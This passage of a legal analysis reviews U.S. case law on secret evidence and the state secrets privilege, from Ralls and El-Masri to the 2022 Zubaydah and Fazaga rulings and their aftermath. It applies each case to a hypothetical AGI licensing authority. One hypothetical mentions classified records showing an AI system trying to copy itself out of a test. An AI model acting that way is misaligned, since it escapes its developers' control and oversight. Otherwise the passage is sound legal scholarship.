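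The finding that the lack of access was harmless is the weakest part of the opinion. The charity had to show what it would have said about documents it had never read, and the judges used those same documents to decide that nothing it said would have helped. Al-Buthe, for example, swore that he would have left the board if he had known that OFAC objected to him. The judges noted that he had stayed on after 2008, when he did know, and in any case treated the charity's support for listed parties as enough. They may have been right about this charity. But if the secret file contains an error that only the accused party could spot, a judge who relies on the file will tend to find the lack of access harmless.

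In June 2012 the government decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the Charity & Security Network, a group that represents non-profits on counterterrorism rules. The requirement to consider a summary or a cleared lawyer therefore remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where several leading AI companies are headquartered. Courts in other circuits may follow it but don't have to.

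### The wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, in or near restricted airspace used by a Navy training range. Ralls told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, only after the deal had closed. CFIUS ordered it to stop building. On September 28, 2012, President Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to sell the companies, saying its owners might take action that threatened national security. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) describes the later appeal ruling as the first to give a company access to any of the evidence in such a review.

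The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the bar did not cover a constitutional challenge to the procedure leading up to that decision, as Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains. Ralls already owned the companies, so the order took its property. It had been able to present its case to CFIUS but had never learned what evidence it had to answer. Drawing on the terrorist-list rulings, the judges held that Ralls should have received notice of the action, the unclassified evidence on which the president relied, and a chance to rebut that evidence.

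The right has considerable limits. The government may withhold the classified evidence. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*, it may also be able to withhold unclassified papers covered by executive privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president. Ralls also could not ask a court to decide whether its wind farms were a threat.

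Ralls also had a property right only because it completed the purchase before notifying CFIUS. Most foreign buyers notify CFIUS before closing, as JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* points out, and a buyer who has not yet closed may have no property to lose. Similarly, a company whose licence was revoked by an AGI body would have a good constitutional claim to the unclassified evidence, but a company applying for its first licence might have none unless the statute entitled every qualified applicant to a licence or gave applicants a hearing.

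On November 21, 2014, the government gave Ralls 3,487 pages of unclassified documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Ralls had won the right to answer the evidence, but the two sides settled in late 2015 before any court decided whether the evidence justified the order.

### Answering evidence one cannot see

The later rulings involve different statutes but point to a fairly consistent rule. When a federal agency takes away property or a similar legal right, it usually owes the person notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. It may give notice afterwards if it has a good reason, such as the risk that money could vanish. The agency may show the classified evidence to the judge alone and rely on it. The Ninth Circuit also expects the agency to state its reasons and make some effort to summarise the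 classified evidence or show it to a lawyer with a security clearance.

Judges have objected to secret evidence as forcefully as anyone, because people cannot rebut what they have not seen. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit ruled for immigrants whom the government wanted to exclude on secret evidence, and said it would be difficult to invent a method that produced more mistakes. A company would face the same risk if an AGI authority relied on classified records showing that the company's system had tried to copy itself out of a test. Without seeing the records, the company could not explain that an engineer had instructed the system to do it.

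The courts accept that secret evidence increases the risk of error, but hold that due process does not forbid every such risk. Its requirements depend on the circumstances, and disclosure might expose an informant or a surveillance method that the government could not replace. The courts also rely on two partial safeguards. The accused party can answer the unclassified evidence and submit its own, and an independent judge reads the classified evidence.

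How much this helps depends on whether the unclassified part of the file reveals the subject of the accusation. When it does, as with the Chechen donation, the party can address the secret evidence indirectly. Otherwise the judge is the only check, and she has no one to tell her about something like the engineer's instructions. She also decides only whether the evidence would support the agency's conclusion, so she may well uphold a decision based on a plausible mistake. No American court in these cases appointed anyone like a British special advocate to argue the party's side.

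The objection is strongest when the secret evidence is the agency's whole case. *Jifry* comes close to allowing an agency to rely on such evidence alone, but it involved foreign pilots whose constitutional rights the court merely assumed. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit treated the question as open for an organisation with a clear right to due process, and neither *Al Haramain* nor *Ralls* settled it. Secret evidence came up again in the later disputes over the drone maker DJI and the video app TikTok. An AGI body could avoid the problem by building an unclassified case strong enough to justify its decision without the secret evidence. If its only evidence of danger was a classified test, it would have to argue that a company can lose its business because of evidence that neither the company nor its lawyers may read.

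## Lawsuits dismissed to protect state secrets, 1977 to 2021

The charities and companies that faced secret evidence in these agency cases at least got a ruling on what the government had done. But when the government claims the state secrets privilege, a judge may dismiss the lawsuit without deciding whether anyone broke the law. *Reynolds* did not end the widows' lawsuit, which they could continue without the accident report.

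A footnote in *Reynolds* described *Totten*, the case of an unpaid Civil War spy, as one that a court could dismiss before considering any evidence because its "very subject matter" was a state secret. From the late 1970s, government lawyers asked courts to dismiss suits about surveillance, weapons and intelligence jobs that did not involve a spy's contract. Appeals courts often agreed, so the state secrets privilege, a rule about evidence, was used to dismiss whole cases.

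### Three grounds for dismissal

In the Ninth Circuit's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc*, decided in 2010, the judges listed three grounds for dismissing a case after a court upholds the privilege:

- The plaintiff cannot prove the claim without the secret evidence.
- The secret evidence would give the defendant a valid defence.
- Secret and harmless facts are so entangled that any trial would carry an unacceptable risk of disclosure, even if both sides could in theory manage with other evidence.

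The opponents of the Vietnam War who brought *Halkin v. Helms* lost for lack of proof. Elsea and Liu explain that the plaintiffs had some evidence that the CIA had targeted them, but to show that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages, they needed records that the government was entitled to withhold. This is the least controversial ground for dismissal, because any plaintiff who lacks evidence loses.

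In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant said that the bureau had rejected him because of his father's ties to socialist organisations. The FBI replied that it had a lawful reason, which was secret. The D.C. Circuit examined the explanation privately, accepted it and ruled against the applicant, who never heard it. The same court held in 2007 that a secret defence must be sound, not merely plausible, to defeat a claim. That ruling came in a suit by Richard Horn, who accused officials of violating his Fourth Amendment rights.

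A court can dismiss a case because of the risk of disclosing state secrets, even if both sides might otherwise be able to argue it. In 1992 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, dismissed a suit over the 1987 missile attack on the USS *Stark*. Injured sailors and relatives of the dead had sued the makers of the ship's weapons system, alleging that it was defective. The allegation itself revealed no secrets, but to decide the case, a court would have needed secret information about whether the system could stop that type of missile and, if so, why it had failed.

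An engineer hurt while testing an AGI authority's secret system could have the same difficulty. Unlike the widows in *Reynolds*, he might be unable to explain the accident without explaining how the system worked.

### A man held by mistake

On December 31, 2003, officials in Macedonia detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent who was travelling there. He said they handed him to the CIA after 23 days, and that its officers flew him to a prison near Kabul, where they held and interrogated him until May 2004. He also said his captors beat and drugged him, and suspected early on that they had the wrong man. He sued George Tenet, the former CIA director, along with three companies and twenty unnamed employees.

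The government asked the trial court to dismiss the suit before any defendant had answered it. Porter Goss, then the CIA director, filed a public declaration and a longer classified one. The judge dismissed the case in May 2006, and three Fourth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in *El-Masri v. United States* (2007).

El-Masri argued that the important facts were already public. A draft report for the Council of Europe had found his account substantially accurate, and President George W. Bush had acknowledged a secret CIA detention programme in September 2006. Judge Robert King replied that the "very subject matter" of a lawsuit means the facts the parties need to win or defend it, not the general story they can tell the press. El-Masri would have had to prove what Tenet and the companies had each done, which would expose how the CIA staffed and supervised its operations. Even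 if Tenet had played no part in the detention, he could not have shown this without describing how the agency made such decisions.

El-Masri offered to let a cleared lawyer see the evidence at a closed trial. The judges said *Reynolds* ruled this out, since privileged evidence must stay out of the case altogether. They had read the classified declaration, which they called crucial, but did not need to examine the evidence behind it.

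King's definition of the subject matter is the important step. *Transformation of the State Secrets Doctrine*, a 2012 law review article, argues that *El-Masri* and *Jeppesen* turned a privilege for evidence into one for facts, so plaintiffs could no longer prove a secret fact even with evidence that was not secret. The Justice Department's 2007 brief opposing Supreme Court review, *El-Masri v. United States*, gives the best reason for this change, which is that an enemy could learn what the CIA had done more reliably from a court's finding than from any newspaper. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

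In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted El-Masri's account and held Macedonia responsible for its part in his treatment. The judgment shows that a court could establish the main events without American files. But the European court did not have to decide whether Tenet was personally liable, the part of the American case that depended most on the CIA's internal workings.

### The flight planner

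Five other men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, an American company, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. They submitted hundreds of pages of public documents, and a company official had reportedly spoken of "torture flights". The government intervened before Jeppesen answered the complaint, and the trial judge dismissed the case.

In April 2009 three appeal judges revived the lawsuit. They held that the privilege covers particular evidence, not whole topics (Aftergood, 2009, *Appeals Court Curbs Use of State Secrets Privilege*). They also warned that if every classified fact counted as a state secret, a president could classify embarrassing information to keep it from the courts.

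Eleven judges then reheard the case and dismissed it by six votes to five in September 2010. Judge Raymond Fisher wrote for five of the six. Lawfare's *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) explains that Judge Carlos Bea cast the sixth vote on a different ground, that the subject of the suit was itself secret under *Totten*.

Fisher agreed that classification alone does not make something a state secret, and that the existence of the rendition programme was no longer one. He assumed the men might be able to prove their case from public documents, but still thought a trial too dangerous, because Jeppesen could say little about what it had done or known without revealing how the CIA did or did not operate. Questioning witnesses is unpredictable, and he thought no protective order could make it safe in this case. Every judge who read the government's classified filing, including the dissenters,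 agreed that it contained some genuine secrets.

Judge Michael Hawkins, writing for the dissenters, objected that nobody knew what Jeppesen's defence would be, since the company had not yet filed one. He wanted the trial judge to make the company answer whatever it safely could, and to rule on specific evidence as the plaintiffs requested it. He was probably right that the majority was guessing about a trial that had not begun. Fisher worried that a mistake during questioning could not be undone, but a judge could have required written answers first and stopped the case if they came too close to a secret.

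The majority suggested that the men seek compensation from the government or ask Congress to pass a special act, and it ordered the government to pay all parties' costs on appeal. Hawkins thought it absurd to send the men to the officials they accused. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2011. The Ninth Circuit limited this kind of dismissal in 2024.

### The stealth aircraft

Secrecy can also prevent the government from collecting money. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers. The work fell behind, and the Navy cancelled the contract for default and wanted back $1.35 billion it had already paid. The companies blamed the delay on the government's failure to share what it knew about stealth technology, and General Dynamics sought to reinstate an award of $1.2 billion,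 according to Courthouse News.

No court could test the companies' explanation without exposing stealth secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that neither side could recover anything. The companies kept the payments they had received but got no damages. Scalia reasoned that both sides must have accepted, when they signed a contract about such secret technology, that a court might be unable to settle their disputes.

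Scalia required only a plausible defence, whereas the D.C. Circuit in Horn's case required one that a judge had found to be sound. Chesney (2011), in *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision in General Dynamics Corp*, cautions against reading the ruling as approval for dismissing other kinds of lawsuit. The Court relied on its power to shape remedies for government contracts, and people who say the CIA kidnapped them never agreed to the risk that state secrets would block their claims.

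A company that sold classified computing services to an AGI body would have good reason to ask for payment in advance, because each side might keep whatever it held when a dispute began. The same rule would work badly for a company whose licence had been revoked, because it would already have lost the licence by the time it sued. If each side kept what it held, the revocation would stand, as the AGI body wanted.

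### The no-fly list

Gulet Mohamed, an American citizen originally from Somalia, was 19 when he learned in early 2011 that he could not fly home from Kuwait to Virginia. He said that Kuwaiti officials had detained and beaten him at the request of the United States. He was eventually allowed to return, and sued over the no-fly list. The Intercept's *Judge Says Government Can’t Use State Secrets to Toss No Fly List* quotes the government's argument that the reasons for any listing were secret and central to his claims.

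In August 2014, Judge Anthony Trenga ordered officials to show him the documents in Mohamed's case, and they complied after objecting. That October he refused to dismiss the case, as FAS's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* recounts. He did not decide whether the documents were privileged, because neither side needed them to argue whether the government had given Mohamed a fair procedure. He described the privilege as a "judicially created rule of evidence", not a form of immunity for the government. In July 2017 he ruled for the government, finding that its revised procedure for contesting a listing was adequate.

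Mohamed lost, but only after the court ruled on his argument. The case could continue because a judge can decide whether the government owes a traveller an explanation without knowing what the explanation would be. A company that complained of receiving no notice from an AGI body could rely on the same reasoning. But if it argued that the evidence did not justify taking its licence, the judge would have to consider the evidence.

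Elsea and Liu describe a dispute that might have shown what happens then. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky Lab. According to the company, the department said it had relied only on unclassified information but had also seen classified information that supported its decision. Kaspersky sued under the APA. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit because a separate statute also banned the software, so cancelling the order would not have helped the company.

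If the department had claimed the privilege over the classified material, the judges could have returned the decision to it because they could not review an incomplete record, or dismissed the suit, as in *Molerio*, because the department could not present its defence. No court has settled which is correct, but returning the decision seems fairer where an agency has chosen to act against a company and controls what goes into the record. If courts dismissed such suits, an AGI body could protect a weak decision from review by putting the reasons for it in a secret file.

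### Counting the cases

The judges in both rendition cases called dismissal exceptional. Chesney (2007), in a brief filed that March, called it a frequent result of claiming the privilege. Both could be accurate, because few lawsuits involve state secrets, but those few often depend on them.

Researchers have counted the cases in different ways. Chesney's law review study (2007) used published opinions issued after *Reynolds*, so it left out cases that settled or ended with an unpublished order. Donohue's *The Shadow of State Secrets* (2010) searched more widely and found more than 100 cases between January 2001 and January 2009. It also covered suits in which contractors tried to use the government's privilege. Cassman's *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe* (2015) assembled more than 300 cases, the largest set studied statistically up to then. *State Secrets Cases* (2017) explains that he started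 with an archive at Georgetown University, corrected and updated it, and removed duplicates.

These totals are not success rates, because a judge may uphold the privilege for some documents and reject it for others, and the government may win the argument about secrecy but lose the case. One lawsuit can also produce several rulings. The political scientists William Weaver and Robert Pallitto reported in 2005 that judges required private inspection of the documents in fewer than a third of the reported cases. That figure does not show whether inspection changes the result, because judges choose when to inspect, as they do in FOIA cases.

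Published opinions also show only part of how judges decide. Trenga later interviewed 31 federal judges for *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (2018) about considerations their opinions leave out. He thought these considerations mattered because the case law gives judges so much freedom.

### The Justice Department's own check

In September 2009, while the Ninth Circuit was considering *Jeppesen*, Attorney General Eric Holder announced a policy meant to limit use of the privilege. An agency had to show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "significant harm" to national defence or foreign relations. The department promised not to defend a claim made to hide lawbreaking, administrative error or embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It would also invoke the privilege no more than necessary, so that cases could continue where possible. A new committee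 of senior officials would review each request.

The department applied the policy to *Jeppesen* and still asked for dismissal. In 2014 FAS knew of no case where officials had narrowed a claim as the policy promised. That September the government claimed the privilege in a private defamation suit between a Greek businessman and the campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran, without publicly explaining the secret at stake. The policy may have stopped some weak claims before they reached a court, but outsiders would seldom hear of those.

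Attorney General Merrick Garland kept the policy and added to it in September 2022. It is uncertain whether the Justice Department still follows it closely. The policy is internal guidance that litigants cannot enforce and any attorney general can change. If an AGI body asked to claim the privilege, the officials reviewing its request would work for the department that had to defend it in court.

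## The 2022 Zubaydah and Fazaga rulings and their aftermath

In March 2022 the Supreme Court decided two state secrets cases on consecutive days. In *Zubaydah* it let the government keep a widely reported fact out of evidence, and in *Fazaga* it held that a surveillance statute had not replaced the privilege. Neither ruling settled when a judge may dismiss a whole lawsuit because the defence depends on secrets. The Ninth Circuit answered that question in detail in December 2024, but the Supreme Court vacated (cancelled) its decision in April 2026 without saying whether it was right.

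### The CIA site in Poland

Pakistani forces working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian, in March 2002. The agency mistakenly thought he was a senior member of al-Qaeda, according to Howe's *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture*. His interrogators in Thailand waterboarded him and deprived him of sleep. In December 2002 the CIA moved him to a second site, which the European Court of Human Rights later found was in Poland. The United States has held him at Guantánamo Bay since 2006.

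Zubaydah's lawyers asked Polish prosecutors in 2010 to charge those responsible for his treatment there. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that the investigation stalled because the United States would not cooperate. The prosecutors reopened it in 2015, and when the United States refused again, they invited Zubaydah to send evidence himself. A federal statute lets American judges order testimony for foreign investigations, so his lawyers sought testimony and documents from the two contractors who had designed the interrogation programme and used it on him. Both men had already testified about it in public, using code names for the sites.

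The government claimed the state secrets privilege. Mike Pompeo, then the CIA director, swore that the contractors' answers would confirm or deny that the site was in Poland, and so reveal whether Poland had helped the CIA. The Ninth Circuit allowed part of the request, reasoning that the location was already public and that two private citizens could not confirm anything on the government's behalf.

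The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that press reports, and even a foreign court's findings, leave doubt that official confirmation would remove. Foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA partly because they trust it to keep secrets, and they might trust it less if an American court could make it admit where it had run a prison. Because the contractors had been central to the programme, their testimony would be equivalent to a disclosure by the CIA.

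In Breyer's argument, the harm depends on who confirms a fact and hardly at all on how many people already believe it. That is plausible for a promise between intelligence services, but much less so for a fact that nobody promised to keep secret. Goitein, in *The State Secrets Sidestep*, calls the ruling a dangerous precedent because it protects information on the public record, and thinks the Court deferred too readily to the government's prediction of harm. She also points out that the decision to end the case depended on the unusual statute Zubaydah had used, so it should carry little weight in ordinary lawsuits.

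An AGI body could rely on *Zubaydah* after a leak. If a newspaper published the body's report on tests of a company's system, an engineer injured in those tests could read the report but might be unable to make the body or its testing contractor confirm that it was genuine. The body would still have to explain how confirmation would cause harm. If no foreign government had contributed to the tests, it could not simply rely on Breyer's reason, which was that confirmation would damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services.

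### How the justices divided

Seven of the nine justices ruled for the government on at least part of the case, and six voted to end it. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined Breyer in holding that the location was privileged and that Zubaydah's request should be dismissed. Breyer thought Zubaydah did not badly need the testimony, because much of it was already public and the government had offered to let him send the Polish prosecutors his own account. Questions about Zubaydah's treatment during the relevant months would also tend to show where he had been.

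Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito agreed that the case should end, but would have started with Zubaydah's need for the evidence. They considered that need so weak that the government's formal claim had to succeed without any inquiry into its reasons. Thomas considered private inspection of the evidence by a judge a last resort even when the need was strong. Breyer wanted a judge to first check that the government had given a valid reason, then use the other side's need to decide how much further to look. Kavanaugh, joined by Barrett, added that the first check was not demanding. He wanted judges to defer to the executive throughout, as Reason reported.

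Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the location was privileged but would have sent the case back so that Zubaydah could remove the references to Poland and ask only what the contractors had done to him, which was not classified. One of his supporters argued on the website Just Security that seven justices believed such questioning must be allowed. That count looks optimistic, since four of the seven refused to send the case back because they thought his treatment could not be separated from the location in this request. They did not rule out a differently worded request, and Justice Neil Gorsuch read them as leaving Zubaydah free to file one.

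Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He began with an old judicial warning that judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what they know as citizens. He argued that the president's power over foreign affairs had to be weighed against the powers of Congress and the judiciary, because Congress had authorised courts to gather evidence for foreign proceedings. In his view, officials classify far too much for a judge to take their word, and he gave the example of a classified memorandum about overclassification. He wrote that the government should give details to support its claim, and that a judge could, and often should, read the evidence privately before deciding.

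Gorsuch also thought the government mainly wanted to obstruct the Polish investigation and avoid, or at least delay, "further embarrassment for past misdeeds". Nobody proved that motive, and the majority's concern about foreign partners would explain the privilege claim without it. He is more convincing about the remedy. The government did not claim that Zubaydah's treatment was secret, so a trial judge could have tried to separate evidence about it from evidence about where he was held, and could still have ended the case if that failed.

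### The informant in Orange County

In 2006 and 2007 the FBI paid Craig Monteilh to pose as a convert to Islam and gather information in mosques in Southern California. In 2009, during an unrelated prosecution, the bureau disclosed that he had been an informant. Yassir Fazaga, an imam, sued in 2011 with two other Muslim men, Ali Malik and Yasser AbdelRahim. They said the FBI had targeted them because of their religion.

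*Brief in Opposition* (Wang, Danforth-Scott and colleagues, 2025) gives the three men's account of what Monteilh did. FBI agents gave him daily quotas of contact details to collect and told him that more devout people were more suspicious. He sometimes left behind car keys that hid a recorder to capture conversations he was not part of. When he tried to incite violence, worshippers reported him to the FBI and obtained a restraining order against him. The FBI denied spying on Muslims indiscriminately. It said in a public declaration that the investigations, called Operation Flex, had focused on fewer than 25 people and that its rules did not allow an investigation based only on religion.

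Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over three kinds of information: whether the FBI had investigated a particular person, why it did so and what it found, and which sources and methods it used. The government asked the trial judge to dismiss the religious discrimination claims on that ground. In 2012 he dismissed them, along with most of the claims about unlawful searches, which the government had not asked him to dismiss on grounds of secrecy.

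The Ninth Circuit reversed most of this in 2020. It held that section 1806(f) of FISA, the 1978 surveillance law, had displaced the privilege for electronic surveillance. The trial judge would therefore have read the secret files privately and decided whether the surveillance was lawful.

In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), all nine justices rejected the view that FISA displaces the state secrets privilege. Justice Alito gave two reasons, according to the official summary. First, FISA never mentions the privilege, and a court should not treat a statute as limiting it without at least clear language from Congress. Second, the privilege does not conflict with the procedure in section 1806(f) of FISA. Under section 1806(f), a judge asks whether surveillance was lawful, while under the privilege the judge asks whether disclosure would harm national security. The two procedures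 also offer different relief, and only the first may require the judge to read the evidence.

Goitein finds it incoherent for the Court to conclude that the procedures can coexist because they are so different. She has a point about the rare case where both apply to the same file, since a judge could not both read the file to decide whether officials broke the law and dismiss the suit because the file was too secret to use. The Court avoided that problem by leaving open whether section 1806(f) covers a suit like Fazaga's. The government says the section applies only when someone challenges the use of surveillance as evidence.

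The justices also declined to decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged and whether the trial judge had been right to dismiss the case.

### Common law or Constitution

The two rulings also left open whether the privilege rests partly on the Constitution or is only a rule of evidence that judges created, which matters to anyone drafting a law for an AGI body. The government argues that it comes partly from Article II, which makes the president commander in chief and gives him his role in foreign affairs. If that is right, the president could object that Congress exceeded its power by making him show secret evidence to a judge or a cleared lawyer. Congress could change the privilege by statute if it is only a rule of evidence.

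*Reynolds* supports the second view, because it described the privilege as well established in the law of evidence. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that filed a brief in *Fazaga*, argues that federal judges developed the privilege in the early twentieth century from their own ideas of good policy, without referring to the Constitution. The government relies mainly on remarks in later cases. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned the White House tapes, the Court connected military and diplomatic secrets with the president's Article II duties. In 1988 it also traced the president's control over security clearances to Article II.

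Congress might still be able to limit the privilege even if it is constitutional. Goitein cites the principle that Congress can limit a presidential power unless that power belongs to the president alone. Congress has regulated secret information for decades, including nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That history makes it hard to argue that the president has exclusive control over such information, though a president could still claim that a particular disclosure rule interfered too much.

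Whichever side is right, Fazaga means that Congress would have to say so expressly if it wanted judges to read an AGI body's secret evidence even when the government claimed the privilege. A general provision for private review, such as section 1806(f), would not be enough.

### What the Ninth Circuit required in 2024

Because FISA did not displace the state secrets privilege, the Ninth Circuit had to apply it. In *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI*, Berzon (2024) wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel on December 20. She first dismissed the constitutional damages claims against individual agents, because the Supreme Court had by then made such claims almost impossible in national security cases.

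She then upheld the claim of privilege. Holder had considered the matter personally, and he did not have to read every document. The judges had studied the government's classified declarations and questioned its lawyers in a closed session, and they were convinced that disclosing at least some of the information would seriously harm national security.

But a valid claim of privilege normally removes evidence and lets the rest of the case continue, as it did in *Reynolds*. Berzon accepted that *Jeppesen*, the Ninth Circuit's 2010 decision about CIA flights, allowed dismissal in exceptional cases. Fazaga argued that *General Dynamics*, the 2011 ruling on the stealth aircraft, had overruled *Jeppesen* on this point. Berzon disagreed because the Supreme Court had decided *General Dynamics* as a matter of contract law. The government relied on two of the grounds for dismissal from *Jeppesen*,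 and she examined them separately.

The first was that secrecy would deprive the government of a valid defence. Berzon held that a defence is valid only if it is "meritorious and not merely plausible", meaning that it would require judgment for the defendant. Her definition follows from the rule's two purposes, which are to spare the government from choosing between revealing a secret and losing a case it deserves to win, and to keep a court from reaching a result it knows to be wrong. Neither problem arises if the secret defence would have failed anyway.

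The trial judge had not made that finding. He had reasoned that the FBI would need secret evidence to show that its investigations had a proper basis, without deciding whether the evidence did show it. Berzon told him to follow a different procedure:

1. The plaintiffs present evidence that is not privileged, enough to support their claims if nobody answers it.
2. The government gives the judge the specific secret information that it says proves its defence.
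3. The judge reads that information privately, weighs it against the plaintiffs' evidence and resolves any factual disputes.
4. If the information clearly entitles the government to judgment, the judge dismisses the claim. Otherwise the secret evidence stays out and the case continues without it.

Berzon admitted that it was "unorthodox" for a judge to find facts on evidence that one side cannot see. She thought the alternative was worse, because a plaintiff could lose a good claim to a defence that might fail once a judge examined it. She also worried that officials who are defending a lawsuit while guarding secrets may unintentionally exaggerate the need for secrecy.

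The second ground was that any trial would risk exposing secrets. Berzon found that the trial judge had not considered enough ways to prevent this. The judge could use unclassified summaries, as judges do in criminal trials, or appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to examine the files and summarise each side's arguments. The government expected to release most of Monteilh's recordings, and more than a decade of litigation had not exposed any secrets. The government could ask for dismissal again if a specific danger appeared.

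### Sealed Case, Molerio and the government's objection

In October 2025, the government asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's ruling. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues argued that the ruling had turned a rule for keeping secrets out of court into a rule for using them there. Under *Reynolds*, they argued, a judge who is satisfied that disclosure would be dangerous should not insist on reading the evidence, but the new procedure would make the government hand it over or give up its defence. They added that some plaintiffs could build a false but believable case from public facts, and the government might pay them to settle to protect the secret.

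The plaintiffs replied that the D.C. Circuit had worked this way for years. In *Molerio*, the 1984 case of the rejected FBI applicant, the judges thought he had enough circumstantial evidence to win over a jury, but they dismissed the case because the bureau's secret explanation had satisfied them that he was wrong. Judge Antonin Scalia, who later wrote *General Dynamics* as a justice, said it would be a "mockery of justice" to hold a trial in which a jury might be persuaded of something the court knew to be false.

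Berzon took the phrase from *In re Sealed Case* (2007), the appeal in Richard Horn's lawsuit. Horn accused an official named Huddle of unlawfully listening to his telephone conversation. The D.C. Circuit refused to dismiss the claim against Huddle merely because some possible defence might involve secrets. The judges wrote that dismissing on that ground would mean virtually every successful claim of privilege ended a lawsuit. They called it unfair to presume that the privilege concealed a valid defence.

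In his December 2025 reply, Sauer answered that neither case went as far as the Ninth Circuit had. Huddle's defence, that he had heard about the conversation from someone else, involved no secrets, so the D.C. Circuit did not need to define a valid secret defence. In *Molerio* the judges learned the truth while checking the claim of privilege, and held no further proceedings to decide who was right. Sauer also relied on a 2004 case about a man who said the government had investigated him for espionage only because he was Jewish. The Sixth Circuit dismissed his suit because the defendants could not explain their actions without privileged information.

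Sauer is right that the full procedure was new. No appeals court had told a trial judge to collect evidence from both sides and resolve their disputes in secret. But the two older cases support the standard the procedure was meant to apply. *Molerio* makes little sense unless the strength of the defence matters, and even the Sixth Circuit looked at sealed material and cited *Molerio* on the danger of a wrong verdict.

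The warning in *Reynolds* helps the government less than it first appears to. It concerned withholding one report, whereas dismissal ends the entire claim, which is a good reason to require more proof. Judges at two levels had also read classified declarations in *Fazaga* without any leak, although the declarations only summarised the secret files. The government could have explained why a particular file was too dangerous even for a judge to see, and Berzon's opinion allowed for that.

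The procedure can also be unfair to plaintiffs. Fazaga could lose because a judge believed an FBI document that Fazaga had never seen and could not answer. Companies and charities faced the same unfairness when agencies relied on classified records. Two FBI agents who were still defendants objected that letting a judge decide disputed facts in private would deny them a jury. Goitein would avoid these problems by treating the privilege like any other, so that the evidence is excluded and the government sometimes loses a case it should have won. She notes that under the present rule the plaintiff always bears the loss, even when the government chose to claim the privilege. The plaintiffs said they would make a similar argument if the Supreme Court heard the case.

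The choice of standard could decide a lawsuit against an AGI body. Suppose a company says that the body revoked its licence to punish it for public criticism, and the body answers that it acted because of a secret test. On the government's view, the judge should dismiss the claim because the body cannot defend itself without the test. Under *Molerio* and the 2024 decision, she would dismiss it only if she had seen enough to conclude that the test really was the reason. A body that had punished a critic and found a secret excuse afterwards would therefore win on the government's view but might well lose under those decisions.

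### The informant changes his story

Between June and September 2025, Monteilh emailed the lawyers six statements withdrawing much of what he had said. He wrote that his sworn declarations were "50-60% lies" or half-truths, that the plaintiffs' lawyers had knowingly helped him submit false declarations, and that he had organised the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI for letting him go to prison. The government asked the trial judge to investigate promptly. The judge preferred to wait for the Supreme Court, so the government suggested that if the justices did not want to hear the case in full, they should cancel the Ninth Circuit's decision and send the case back.

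The plaintiffs called the statements unsworn letters. The government replied that Monteilh had authenticated the first three under oath when he appeared unexpectedly at a hearing in July. But the sentence most useful to the FBI, that Operation Flex "did not 'target' the Muslim community", came in his sixth statement, which he sent in September, after the hearing.

Monteilh's credibility matters because the government says only he and the agents know what instructions he received. The plaintiffs say they can also use the recordings, his notes and the FBI's written orders to him, at least one of which the government has declassified. A written order might be better evidence of his instructions than testimony from a witness who has contradicted his own sworn account. Both sides agreed that the trial judge should examine his statements, but the plaintiffs saw no reason to set aside the Ninth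 Circuit's ruling first, since it had not depended on whether he was truthful.

The justices listed the case for nine private conferences, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2025). On April 6, 2026, they granted the petition, vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to the trial court. The order in the Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al. v. Yassir Fazaga, et al* (2026) directs the trial court only to reconsider the case "in light of recent factual developments" and the government's motion to dismiss. It does not decide whether a secret defence must be valid, or whether a judge may use privileged evidence to find out.

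The formal judgment followed on May 8 and removed the trial judge's reason for waiting. If he finds that the plaintiffs cannot support their claims without Monteilh, they could lose before the court considers the secret evidence. If he finds that they can, the same dispute over the government's defence will probably return.

Until then, *Jeppesen* applies in the Ninth Circuit, but lawyers there have no clear definition of a valid defence. The court adopted the D.C. Circuit's definition in its 2020 opinion, and Berzon held that the definition survived the Supreme Court's 2022 reversal. The government disputed that, and her ruling is now vacated too. Judges can still find her reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them. In the D.C. Circuit, where people often sue federal agencies, *Molerio* and *In re Sealed Case* remain in force.

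### The deportation flights

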